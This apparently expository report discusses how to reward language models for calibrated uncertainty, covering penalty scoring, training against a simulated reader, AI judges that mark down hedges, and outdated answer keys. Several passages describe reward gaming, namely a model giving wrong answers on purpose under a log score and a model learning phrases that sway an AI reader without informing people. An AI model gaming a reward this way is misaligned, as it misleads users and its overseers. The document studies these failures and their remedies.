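Researchers tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 factual questions, both with ordinary marking and with stated penalties for errors. To make a model more cautious, they had it answer each question twice and say nothing if the answers disagreed. With ordinary marking, this extra step looked like a mistake because it cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%. With a stated penalty of one point per error, it raised Gemini's average score from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. When the stated penalty was three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the extra step, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing.

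Applying the penalty seems to matter more than announcing it. When Kalai and colleagues applied the one-point penalty without mentioning it in the question, the cautious version still scored higher for every model. Announcing the penalty is useful mainly for testing whether a model can adjust its caution when told to. The experiment tested scoring methods and did not train any models. Its scores gave no credit for intermediate answers such as "probably not".

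Anyone using any of these rewards must also decide what counts as a right answer when evidence is missing. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should say "not enough information" with complete confidence or make a guess with almost none. For untested claims, it should arguably do both. "Nobody has tested this supplement" is a factual claim, and an assistant that has searched well can be confident of it. The assistant should estimate separately how likely the supplement is to work.

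### Training on what readers infer

A reward can also depend on what a reader concludes. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, this way:

1. They took trivia questions with known answers and turned each into a request for a paragraph on the subject.
2. The model wrote many paragraphs for each request. A stronger model combined them into one that expressed confidence according to how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named one band and 5% named another, the summary would say that the first was much more likely.
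3. They trained the model to write paragraphs like these summaries.
4. The model then wrote new paragraphs. A simulated reader, also an AI model, read each one and assigned probabilities to possible answers to the original question.
5. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that this reader gave to the right answer. It is highest when the reader is certain of the right answer and falls steeply as that probability approaches zero.

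Damani and colleagues warn that a logarithmic score can lead a model to give wrong answers on purpose. This danger arises when the score depends on the model's confidence in an answer it has chosen, because it can choose one that is sure to be wrong. Here the score depends on how strongly the reader believes the true answer, and the model can't change which answer is true. Hedging everything also earns a low score, because a reader who learns nothing will give the right answer a low probability.

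People who read the trained model's paragraphs made much better calibrated predictions than people who read paragraphs from a version trained only to be accurate, and their predictions were right at least as often. With simulated readers, the advantage also held for science questions and short biographies, which the model had not been trained on.

The method can miss uncertain wording that is still misleading. In one of those biographies, of the Formula One car designer Rory Byrne, the model wrote that it was "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland". He was born in South Africa. The sentence sounds modest, but a reader will infer that he was born in one of those two countries. The reward would have discouraged this only if a training question had asked where he was born.

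### Simulated readers who differ from people

A company can't pay people to read every paragraph during training, so the reader has to be a model. The model being trained may then learn phrases that influence the simulated reader but mean little to people. To discourage this, Band and colleagues penalised the model for straying too far from how it wrote before this stage of training. They also tested the finished model with human readers, and the results closely matched those from simulated readers. That is good evidence for the method as a whole, though it doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

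The test was also easy for a simulated reader, because a phrase like "with 75% confidence" means much the same to a machine as to a person. Even two people can take "there is no evidence" differently. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, false headlines became more believable when an AI fact-checker said it was unsure about them. A simulated reader that took "I'm not sure" literally would not have shown this effect.

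Band and colleagues also told their human readers to ignore anything they already knew. That makes sense for obscure trivia, but a parent who has heard for years that vaccines cause autism won't set that aside. Before relying on a simulated reader for no-evidence statements, a company should show people a sample of the answers, without asking them to ignore their opinions, and check whether the simulated reader predicts their beliefs. If it doesn't, the company can retrain it on what those people said.

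### Graders who mark down hedges

If an AI judge gives hedged answers lower scores, a model trained on those scores will learn to leave hedges out. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five judges on answers that people had already marked right or wrong. The researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure", which didn't affect whether an answer was right, and had the judges mark the answers against a reference.

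GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers in their original form but only 73.7% with hedges added. Llama 3 8B, the smallest judge, dropped from 95.0% to 47.8%, while GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more of the answers with hedges. Human accuracy barely differed, at 87.3% on a sample of plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones.

In a second experiment, a judge compared whole answers from a stronger and a weaker model. It preferred the stronger model's answers 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to them. Some drop is reasonable, because an unnecessary "I'm not sure" makes a right answer less useful, but a drop this large is hard to defend.

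These judges are old, and newer ones may instead reward unnecessary hedges, as Liao and colleagues' AI reviewers seemed to. A company can't assume that its judge favors or penalizes hedges. It can find out by having the judge mark the same answers with and without a hedge, including some that need one.

Rewording the judge's instructions helped in the 2024 study but didn't solve the problem. A more promising remedy is to separate the hedge from the answer before the answer is graded. In Damani and colleagues' method, the model writes its answer and its confidence in separate places, and the program that checks the answer processes only the answer. Their results suggest that this works for short answers. It is harder to do with ordinary prose, where a word like "probably" may be essential to the meaning of the sentence.

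Human raters can cause the same trouble. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that systems trained on human ratings inherit the raters' preference for confident answers. This doesn't contradict the 2024 study, whose participants were even-handed but were judging whether answers were correct. Raters may need a narrower question, such as "Which answer describes this evidence accurately?", because asking which answer they prefer invites them to choose the confident one.

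### Answer keys that go out of date

Saeed and Razniewski checked their articles between January and March 2026 and warn that a claim nobody could verify then may since have become verifiable or turned out to be false. An outdated answer key does more damage in training than in a one-off study. If the key lists a migraine drug as untested and a good trial comes out in May, an assistant that finds and reports the trial will lose marks, so it will learn to ignore what it found.

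The obvious way to keep reference answers from going out of date is to store the date and details of the search with each one, as careful medical reviewers do, and to repeat the search before using the answer again. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly these answers go out of date or how often a company would need to check them. "No evidence" answers should be rechecked first, because a single new study can make one wrong.

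Constructed pairs don't have this problem, because the evidence is part of the question and never changes. But Min and colleagues found that models that do well on invented lists can do badly on real documents. A company could train mainly on constructed pairs, then test the model on a smaller set of real claims and have people repeat the searches shortly before each test.
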